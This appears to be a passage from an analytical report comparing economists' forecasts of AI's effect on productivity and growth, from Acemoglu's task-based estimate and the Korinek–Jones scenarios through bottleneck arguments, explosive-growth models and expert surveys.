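| 2 | 30% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, a task's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, so each further saving is worth less. Acemoglu uses an elasticity of 0.5, from a study by Anders Humlum.

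The theorem can also mislead where monopolies or price controls keep prices from reflecting value. It assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. And it covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it would miss most of the value of a new drug.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the formula to the United States over ten years. The journal version of his paper, from October 2024, in effect multiplies four factors:

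0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

TFP therefore rises by at most 0.66 percent over the decade. People often quote 0.71 percent, which comes from the April 2024 draft. The draft's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The two estimates differ mainly because the draft used a different labor share of costs, 57 percent.

The 20 percent measures task exposure. Acemoglu calculated it from how Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated what AI could do, weighting each occupation by its total pay.

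The 23 percent is the share of exposed tasks on which AI would be worth its cost. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, and Acemoglu applies it to AI in general.

The 27 percent is the saving in labor costs where firms use AI. It is the average result of two experiments, one on short writing tasks and one on customer service. Labor makes up about 53 percent of total costs in the industries concerned, so a 27 percent saving on labor cuts total costs by 14.4 percent.

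The 23 percent looks like the weakest of the four. A factory that wants cameras to spot faulty parts may have to collect pictures and train a model for that one job, and the job is often too small to repay the expense. A general AI product usually needs no such training, so it should be worth using for many more small jobs. If every exposed task were worth giving to AI, the total would be 2.9 percent. Acemoglu's own checks, which add a larger gain from an experiment with programmers or assume cheaper chips, raise his original total only to about 0.9 percent.

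Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP, which also gains from new investment, by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or by up to 1.56 percent if AI triggers as much investment as earlier automation did. He warns that the additional investment doesn't make people better off, because they have to consume less to pay for it.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if success is simple to measure and depends in a fairly simple way on what one does. Boiling an egg is easy in this sense, and so is writing a standard piece of code, even if most people couldn't write it.

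Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on many details of the patient's history, and there is no large, reliable record of which diagnoses were right. An AI model therefore has to learn mostly by copying doctors, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average doctor, which leaves little to gain.

He estimates that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others. These assumptions multiply the result by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.80, which lowers it to 0.53 percent. He calls them speculative.

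AI is still weakest at tasks where nobody can check the answer, as Acemoglu argued, but its progress on them has lagged less than his argument suggests. For example, Microsoft's diagnostic system outscored physicians on difficult medical cases, although those cases had known answers, whereas the cause of a cough in an ordinary clinic often isn't known.

Acemoglu also doubts that everything AI adds to GDP will be worth having. Deepfakes, addictive apps and the defenses that firms buy against AI-assisted hackers all generate sales. In one very speculative calculation, AI raises GDP by 2 percent while making people 0.72 percent worse off.

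### The Penn Wharton estimate

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same formula but expects TFP and GDP to be 1.5 percent higher by 2035. Arnon explains in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that his exposure figure is 40 percent, compared with Acemoglu's 20 percent, mainly because the two economists interpret the same ratings differently.

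Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups, scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of a task. According to Arnon, Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half of the work, and he excluded the whole 0.5 group because he took the score to mean exactly half. Arnon includes this group with a weight of 70 percent and also gives more weight to the next group up. His reading seems better because it follows the original definitions of the ratings.

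Arnon keeps the 23 percent, so AI eventually affects just under 10 percent of today's GDP. That share grows to about 15 percent over two decades. Labor savings start at 25 percent and rise to 40 percent over the coming decades.

He also multiplies by an adoption rate, which Acemoglu's formula lacks, so the forecast boost changes from year to year. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades as firms run out of new uses. The total gain reaches nearly 3 percent by 2055 and only 3.7 percent by 2075, because AI almost entirely raises the level of productivity rather than its long-run growth rate.

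Arnon's adoption curve may be too slow. He bases it on earlier technologies, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using ten years after launch, but generative AI reached 45 percent of American workers in three and a half years. The comparison is rough, because most of those workers use it lightly and his rate counts tasks instead of workers. Even so, the peak could easily come before 2032.

### Forecasts that hold AI still

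Cunningham complained that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities, citing as examples Acemoglu's forecast and one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The 27 percent saving supports his point. The writing experiment used the first version of ChatGPT, whose model could handle programming tasks of about 30 seconds, but the formula applies the result to a decade in which the time horizon has already passed a day.

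The criticism applies only partly to the other factors. Acemoglu says the exposure ratings allow for some expected improvements, such as new software built on language models, and Arnon assumes the savings grow slowly.

The assumption that AI's abilities won't improve doesn't explain why Acemoglu's estimate is so low. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 forecasts with their assumptions. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and made the same assumption about AI's abilities, but they interpreted the evidence on each factor differently. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

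Better AI could raise the result by doing the same tasks more cheaply or by taking on more tasks. The first gain is limited, because even if AI did all the work on Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, the saving would be 0.046 × 0.53, or about 2.4 percent. A much larger forecast has to assume that AI will do a larger share of the economy's tasks.

### An experiment with thirteen models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses a measured trend instead of a fixed saving. Ali Merali of Yale recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online platform, after a screening test that rejected about 90 percent of applicants. He gave some of them a language model, chosen at random from 13, and the rest worked without AI. Both groups wrote reports, evaluated contracts and analyzed test results, taking about 26 minutes per task. Participants earned $15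 for each acceptable piece of work, plus another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least 5 out of 7.

People with AI finished faster, so they earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, and their grades were 0.6 points higher. Each year of model progress cut the time they took by 8 percent.

That rate is uncertain, since its p-value of about 0.04 implies a 95 percent interval from almost zero to about 15 percent a year. The fall was 10.7 percent for analysis and writing and 4.8 percent for tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart and emailing it. The 4.8 percent fall could have been chance. But participants had only a plain text chatbot, so the experiment is a poor guide to what today's agents can do.

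On the analytical tasks, people using the strongest models earned an average grade of about 4.3, roughly the same as people using weak models. The strongest models earned grades above 6 on their own, so the participants evidently made the best drafts worse. If office workers do the same, some of the benefit of better AI will depend on people learning when to leave its work unchanged.

### Testing the step to 20 percent

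Merali's forecast of 20 percent uses a productivity gain of 175 percent per task. He gets it by carrying the 81 percent from the experiment forward along the 8 percent trend to the middle of the decade:

1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75

The forecast is about 28 times Acemoglu's draft estimate of 0.71 percent, but better AI accounts for only a factor of 2.4. Working 175 percent faster saves 64 percent of the time, compared with Acemoglu's 27 percent. The forecast also uses the speed-up in place of the time saving, which multiplies the result by another 2.75. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from dropping the 23 percent limit, on the grounds that running AI costs almost nothing compared with professional wages. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot but much less so for agents, given how much agent time OpenAI's researchers use.

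The affected labor makes up 11.3 percent of the economy, which is exposure (0.199) times labor's share of costs (0.57), and its cost falls to 36 percent of what it was. If workers can move freely between tasks, the formula for large changes gives a 20 percent rise in output only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 2. With Acemoglu's elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 10 percent.

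Using the midpoint, by contrast, understates the gain, because productivity at the end of the decade depends on the AI available then. If the trend continues, workers with AI would by that time be more than four times as productive as those without it. With an elasticity of 0.5, this raises the gain to about 13 percent if firms use AI for every exposed task, or 6 percent if they use it for half of them.

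An estimate of 6 to 13 percent seems a fairer reading of the experiment than 20 percent, and it is still about ten to twenty times Acemoglu's figure. But it depends on his list of exposed tasks. The study assumes that AI gets much faster at these tasks over ten years but doesn't learn to do any others.

### A model in which everything grows

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) let AI's reach, use and benefits all grow together. The paper comes from The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

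The model splits the economy into many small tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Labor or capital performs each task, whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers.

Reach is the share of all work tasks that AI affects, and diffusion is the share of that work for which people actually use it. The gain is the rise in productivity each time they use it. The automation share is the share of AI use in which AI does the work alone rather than assisting a person.

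| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (reach × diffusion) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

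Hulten's theorem gives a first estimate of each result. The paper expresses gains as logarithms, so 57 percent becomes 0.45. Labor receives 60 percent of income, and in the substantial scenario

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or a gain in TFP of about 3.2 percent. The exact answer is 2.9 percent, so the approximation is good enough here. In the extreme scenario it gives about 14 percent instead of 13.

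The inputs for reach, diffusion and gain are each 2.5 to 3 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so the productivity gain, which is their product, is about 20 times as large. Two forecasters who disagree moderately about each input could therefore predict very different productivity gains.

### What the scenarios do to output and pay

| Result in January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
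|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
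| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because AI also leads to more investment. When capital takes over a task, the people who used to do it can produce something else, and the economy needs more computers and other equipment per worker. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the additional equipment contributes about 5 points of the 8.3 percentage point gain in GDP. Acemoglu's warning applies here too, because the additional equipment costs money.

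The results are sensitive to how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply increases by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher instead of 32, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at today's return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

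Labor's share falls because automating a task transfers its whole wage bill to the owners of capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the extreme scenario, labor receives 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and practically all of the gain goes to owners of capital.

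Wages rise most in jobs that AI cannot do. If AI makes it cheap to design buildings, for example, developers want to build more and need more electricians. Few accountants can retrain as electricians quickly, so electricians' wages rise while unemployed accountants look for work. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 18 percent in the extreme scenario.

These labor market figures depend heavily on how fast wages adjust, and the paper acknowledges that there is no agreed value for this. If wages for cognitive work could fall freely, they would end up 42 percent lower, with almost no additional unemployment. If they hardly moved, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

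### Which scenario the early data fit

The paper places the Penn Wharton forecast among earlier forecasts that resemble its substantial scenario, but that forecast, Arnon's 1.5 percent by 2035, is much closer to the modest scenario. The modest scenario is less cautious than it looks, because it adds slightly more to GDP by 2030 than Acemoglu's highest estimate for a full decade.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. Running each person's answers through the model gives a median rise in GDP of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

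Data on AI use suggest that the modest scenario may be too low. It assumes people will do 4 percent of work with AI in 2030, but workers already reported using AI for 6.3 percent of their hours in the second quarter of 2026. They also reported that it saved them time equal to 2.2 percent of all hours, which implies a gain of about 35 percent on the work they did with it, the same as in the modest scenario. With these numbers, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.60 × 0.063 × 0.30, or 1.1 percent, compared with the scenario's 0.7 percent in 2030.

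Self-reports could easily be too high by a factor of two, and most executives had seen no effect on productivity. The paper's starting point of 1.4 percent is deliberately conservative because it excludes any gains from tasks for which people rarely use AI. Even so, if the surveys are roughly right, the economy could pass the modest scenario well before 2030.

### Why the model stops at 2030

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model leaves out robots, so AI never affects physical work in it. That simplification is reasonable for four years but doubtful for ten.

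The model also leaves out any feedback from research to AI, so it cannot produce runaway growth. AI speeds up research a little by making the economy richer, which raises research budgets. But new ideas take decades to build up, and by 2030 the extra research adds less than 1 percent to the stock of ideas, even in the extreme scenario.

The table nevertheless extends the paper's curves for reach and diffusion, and its straight line for the gain per task, past 2030 to the start of 2036. It applies the exact formula for TFP and leaves out the small effect of new ideas. The results illustrate what the assumptions imply, but the paper makes no such forecast.

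| Scenario extended to January 2036 | Share of all work done with AI | TFP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 16% | +3% |
| Substantial | 51% | +18% |
| Extreme | 62% | +51% |

From 2030 to 2036, the modest gain roughly quadruples and the substantial one grows sixfold, so a forecast that looks cautious for 2030 can still imply a very different economy in 2036. The extreme scenario reaches the model's limit by 2036 because AI already takes part in 99 percent of cognitive work. After that, output can grow much faster than before only if machines also start doing physical work.

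## Bottlenecks, automated research and the limits of growth

Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people still do all the physical work, which the economy can't do without. Economists who agree about AI's abilities can therefore disagree enormously about growth, depending on how long they expect the remaining human work to hold it back.

### Two tasks and an elasticity of 0.5

Imagine an economy that needs only desk work and physical work, and spends the same amount on each. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output is

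Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a is the amount of desk work, b is the amount of physical work, and both start at 1. If AI multiplies the amount of desk work by 10, output rises from 1 to 1.82. If AI multiplies it by 100, output reaches 1.98. Even infinite desk work can only shrink 1/a to zero, so output at most doubles. Extra building plans are of little use if nobody is free to build.

The limit is higher if desk workers can change jobs. If they all move to physical work, b doubles and output quadruples. For tasks that make up a share s of the economy, the limit with free movement is

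highest possible output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

which has the same form as the limit that Tadepalli derives for AI research. Retraining takes time, so the doubling is a better guide to the first few years and the quadrupling to later ones. Either would be a huge change for a real economy, since doubling output in ten years takes growth of 7 percent a year. The gain is modest only in comparison with the infinite improvement in desk work.

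### Baumol and AI's share of spending

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same happens in other work whose productivity grows slowly, such as nursing and teaching, and these sectors take up a growing share of spending. AI Frontiers applies this "cost disease" to AI, arguing that if AI speeds up manufacturing and IT but barely affects health care and education, the economy will keep shifting towards the sectors that AI helps least.

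The next table shows the same effect in the two-task economy, assuming that workers can change jobs.

| Cost of desk work | Amount of desk work | Total output | Desk work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A quarter | 2.7 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 1/25 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 18 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1/10,000 | 198 | 3.9 | 1% |

If the elasticity is below one, desk work's share of spending falls sharply even as the amount of desk work grows rapidly. This weakens its effect on GDP, because statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. When desk work has fallen to 1 percent of spending, another doubling adds at most about 1 percentage point to growth. If the elasticity is above one, desk work's share rises instead. At an elasticity of 2, cutting the cost of desk work to a quarter would raise its share of spending from 50 to 80 percent.

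AI's share of the economy rises as AI takes on new tasks and, if the elasticity is below one, falls as AI gets cheaper at old ones. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the rate of price decline that Korinek and McKelvey estimate, spending on a fixed set of AI tasks would shrink by about three quarters a year relative to other spending. AI revenue has instead multiplied, so new tasks and new users have more than made up for falling prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

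If there were no new tasks left for AI to take on, its share of spending would peak and then fall, even if people used more of it every year. Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now, while producing far more food. So a forecast that AI will take 1 percent of spending in 2036 could mean either that AI hardly matters or that it does most desk work for almost nothing.

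The drop in output from losing AI would distinguish these cases. When the price of desk work falls to a hundredth of its old level, desk work accounts for only 9 percent of spending, but a return to the old price would reduce output by 70 percent.

### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has been on leave at Anthropic since June 30, 2026, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The weak links are tasks still done by people, who improve slowly, while machines improve quickly at everything else. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) says weak links will slow AI's effects but not prevent them. American output per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent if AI removes nearly all the weak links, and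 his time frame is 25 to 30 years.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that, within individual tasks in key sectors of the American economy, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes years afterwards. A machine may be barely cheaper than the worker when it takes over, but with a 3-point advantage it is about a third more productive after ten years than the worker would have been.

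In an early version of Jones and Tonetti's (2026) projections, automation speeds up growth for decades, but output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19 percent higher by 2060. The 2040 figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti warned in their March draft that the numbers might change.

AI has recently improved much faster than machines did in the past, so forecasts based on this history could be too pessimistic. But faster improvement on tasks that AI already does can't remove the bottleneck. In the two-task economy, if workers don't switch tasks, increasing desk work from 10 times its original amount to an infinite amount raises output only from 1.82 to 2.

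Because of weak links, a failure also reduces output more than a success of the same size raises it. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti that a tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, whereas a tenfold loss on the same tasks initially cuts output by 68 percent. An elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.2 reproduces the larger figure if nobody changes jobs. If workers could move to the failing tasks, the loss would be only about 6 percent, so most of the damage comes from having no time to adjust. Neely gives the example of a router at a radio facility in Arkansas that flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026 and stopped flights across the country.

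### The case for double-digit growth

People have been automating work since the spinning jenny, yet growth has stayed steady. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of this process. In their account, growth can stay steady because machines take on more tasks while the tasks they already do get cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, and these two effects offset each other. The argument for much faster growth is that this balance ends when machines can do nearly everything.

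**AI replaces labor.** Today, if the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because each worker can use only so many. Machines that work by themselves remove this limit, so doubling the machines doubles the output.

**The economy reinvests its output in more AI and machines.** Once machines do all the work, the growth rate is

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

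Suppose annual output equals a third of the capital stock and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year. If the economy saves 22 percent of its output, close to the current American investment rate, it grows about 2 percent a year. Full automation would not speed up growth without more saving or more productive machines. Saving half of output would raise growth to 11.7 percent. If the saving rate stayed at 22 percent but each machine produced twice as much, growth would be 9.7 percent.

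The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gets a similar split from his own model of automation. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that the result depends on how saving responds. Higher saving is plausible because automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it, but no large modern economy is known to have saved half its income for long.

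Machines also take time to build more machines. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast the existing stock of factories and equipment could reproduce itself if labor were free. Part 2 also accounts for the transition from today's economy, in which only a small fraction of production goes into capital goods. It finds that energy production could double within about four years of full automation, an average growth rate of 19 percent a year, but not within two years, even with full reinvestment. For this doubling to finish by 2036, full automation would have to come by about 2032.

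**Automated research makes each machine more productive.** Reinvestment alone can make growth fast, but it can't keep making it faster. That takes better technology, for which economists commonly use the idea-production equation

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. As in Tadepalli's formulas, duplicated work lowers λ, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for technology of δR^λ/A^β, which rises only if

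λ × growth of R > β × growth of A

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that β is about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1. Steady technological growth therefore requires research effort to grow three times as fast as technology. For computer chips they estimated a β of 0.2.

While people do the research, R can't keep up for long, because the number of researchers depends on population. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives this as the reason growth stopped accelerating. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then richer families began having fewer children, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can build more AI researchers.

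If machines do all the research and society spends a constant share of output on them, R grows as fast as output. In the standard growth model with a fixed population, output grows faster than technology by a factor of one divided by labor's share of income, because better technology also leads to more investment. Putting this into the inequality gives a simple condition for acceleration:

labor's share of income < λ/β

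With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, growth accelerates once labor's share falls below a third. Labor's share is about 60 percent now, and it is still 45 percent in 2030 even in the extreme scenario. This is only a rough test, because β is uncertain and labor's share can change with the price of AI. But it shows a second way that bottlenecks limit growth. As long as the economy depends on human work, labor's share stays high, and less of each advance goes into producing the next one.

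### Three models of the feedback loop

Economists have built several models that combine these steps. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, starts with investment in computing. More computing and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Users can change how much computing full automation requires and how much it costs to expand investment quickly. With the default settings, world economic growth in the model reaches tens of percent a year before AI has automated every task.

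The GATE model assumes that investors know what their spending will eventually earn. Under that assumption, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, whereas Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on all capital projects that year. Either real investors were missing an extraordinary opportunity, or they had good reasons to doubt the returns. In both cases, GATE is more useful for exploring what an economy could do than for predicting what it will do.

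Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published scenarios in 2024 that differ in how fast AI moves from simple tasks to complex ones. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, some work always remains for people and growth can stay close to normal. In two other scenarios, AI can do everything, within 20 years in one and five in the other. AI Frontiers reports that growth in these scenarios reaches 18 percent a year. Wages rise at first, while labor is scarce compared with machines, but collapse once automation passes a certain threshold, even before AI can do every task. Because the scenarios assume a date for full automation, the 18 percent figure is not evidence that automation will happen that fast.

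*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent result. It divides the economy into sectors whose discoveries help one another, so better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. The paper calls this a technological feedback loop. In a separate economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states this type of condition in terms of money: each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

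Together, the loops can make growth accelerate even when each is too weak to do so alone. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so this result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

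The six years begin only when AI has fully automated software research. The AI Futures Project forecasts that coding alone will be automated in December 2031, so the most dramatic growth would then come after 2036. If software research were fully automated in 2029, some of that growth could fall within the ten-year period.

### Moll and Imas's objection

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it could reach 30 percent or more.

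They advise people to ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and being ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. At the higher rate, people would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years. The exercise is a useful check, though it relies on intuitions formed in an economy growing at 2 percent.

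Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. A souped-up version of the model they teach undergraduates produces one with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that all of the following assumptions would have to hold at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
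- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The spending assumption conflicts with Baumol's observation. As automated products get cheaper, people are likely to spend more on things that machines can't fully supply, such as land, messy work or services that customers want from a human. If so, the fastest-growing products make up a shrinking share of GDP.

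The assumption about buyers matters because fast growth requires so much investment. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, which could leave companies with too little return on AI innovation. If the economy saves half of its output, for example, consumers buy only the other half, but investors must still expect the new factories to be profitable.

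Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They are much more likely to win the bet than to be right about their main claim. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, for example, that claim would have failed, but they could still win the bet.

### How believers in faster growth can reply

Moll and Imas are probably wrong that double-digit growth needs all of their assumptions. In the reinvestment formula, growth reaches 11.7 percent with no research if machines do all the work and saving is high enough. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automated software research makes up for very limited automation elsewhere. A stronger assumption can therefore compensate for a weaker one, although each alternative still requires something extreme.

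The best reply from those who expect explosive growth is that AI may learn to do the bottleneck tasks too. As other work gets cheaper, the wages of the remaining workers rise, which makes their jobs more profitable to automate. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones agrees that removing bottlenecks could raise growth substantially, but he expects it to take decades.

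Running a million AI researchers at once doesn't help much if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual way to predict an explosion is to check whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it. If research is harder to do in parallel than the usual model assumes, this test can predict an explosion too early.

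The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He shows that progress can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and stresses how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If researchers need at least three months to train and test each new model, for example, they can complete no more than 40 rounds in ten years. New chip factories take years to build, so a loop that depends on them could complete only a few rounds.

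So far, the economic data support the skeptics. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, find only small effects of AI on overall productivity and attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate generative AI. In May, AI Frontiers found no clear increase in patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. AI systems have since proved many long-open mathematical conjectures, which shows that they can replace scarce research talent in at least one field, but mathematicians don't need to run clinical trials or build prototypes. A better sign of a coming explosion would be research output in many fields growing with computing power instead of the number of researchers.

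None of this evidence can rule out a later acceleration, because nobody has yet automated a whole field of research that depends on experiments.

### The numbers that separate the two sides

The limit for movable workers shows how much automation each growth forecast requires. The table is based on the assumptions that the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI and that AI does its share of the work for almost nothing by 2036.

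| Average growth over ten years | GDP in 2036, compared with no AI | Share of today's work AI must do if elasticity is 0.5 | If elasticity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.3 times | 11% | 18% |
| 10% | 2.1 times | 31% | 45% |
| 20% | 5.1 times | 56% | 73% |
| 30% | 11 times | 70% | 86% |

AI has to take over 1 to 2 percent of the remaining human work each year to reach Moll and Imas's baseline, and 4 to 6 percent for growth to average 10 percent. A single year of 10 percent growth late in the decade would take much less automation overall, but AI would still have to take over work at about the higher rate for a short time.

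Jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of American wages. If AI took over nearly all of that work by 2036, it could just about support average growth of 10 percent, even at the lower elasticity. Growth of 20 or 30 percent would also require robots to do much of the physical work.

The true requirements could be lower, because the table leaves out the extra investment that more than doubles the effect on GDP in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. They could also be higher, because AI is not free and displaced workers don't all find other jobs quickly.

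Nobody knows the right elasticity for the whole economy. Jones co-wrote the scenarios that use 0.5, but a value of 0.2 best matches the 68 percent loss in his work with Tonetti. If the elasticity were one, no finite share of human work would cap output. At any value below one, forecasters can learn more from counting the tasks AI takes over each year than from measuring how much it improves at tasks it already does.

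## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts did

No model convincingly covers every step from AI test scores to economic growth, so a single growth forecast for the next decade requires combining the steps by judgment. Researchers have asked economists, AI company staff and others to make such forecasts. Most respondents expect AI to improve a great deal but economic growth to rise only a little.

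### Much better AI, slightly faster growth

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed of these surveys between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. It questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or in policy research, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The economists included AI specialists and Nobel Prize winners.

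*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes three levels that AI might reach by 2030. The probabilities below are the average estimates of the economists surveyed.

| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all five-day freelance programming jobs; taxis that drive anywhere a person can | 47% |
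| Rapid | Better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents chose the scenario closest to their view, so "slow" also covers the possibility that AI hardly improves at all.

The median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year in every group. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect growth of about 4 percent, and the economists alone expect 3.5 percent. The survey asked about 2030 and 2050, not 2036. Compared with the usual baseline of 2.0 percent, ten years of 2.5 percent growth would make GDP 5 percent higher, and ten years of 4 percent growth would make it 21 percent higher.

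In their written explanations, the economists mentioned slow and uneven adoption, an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Most respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

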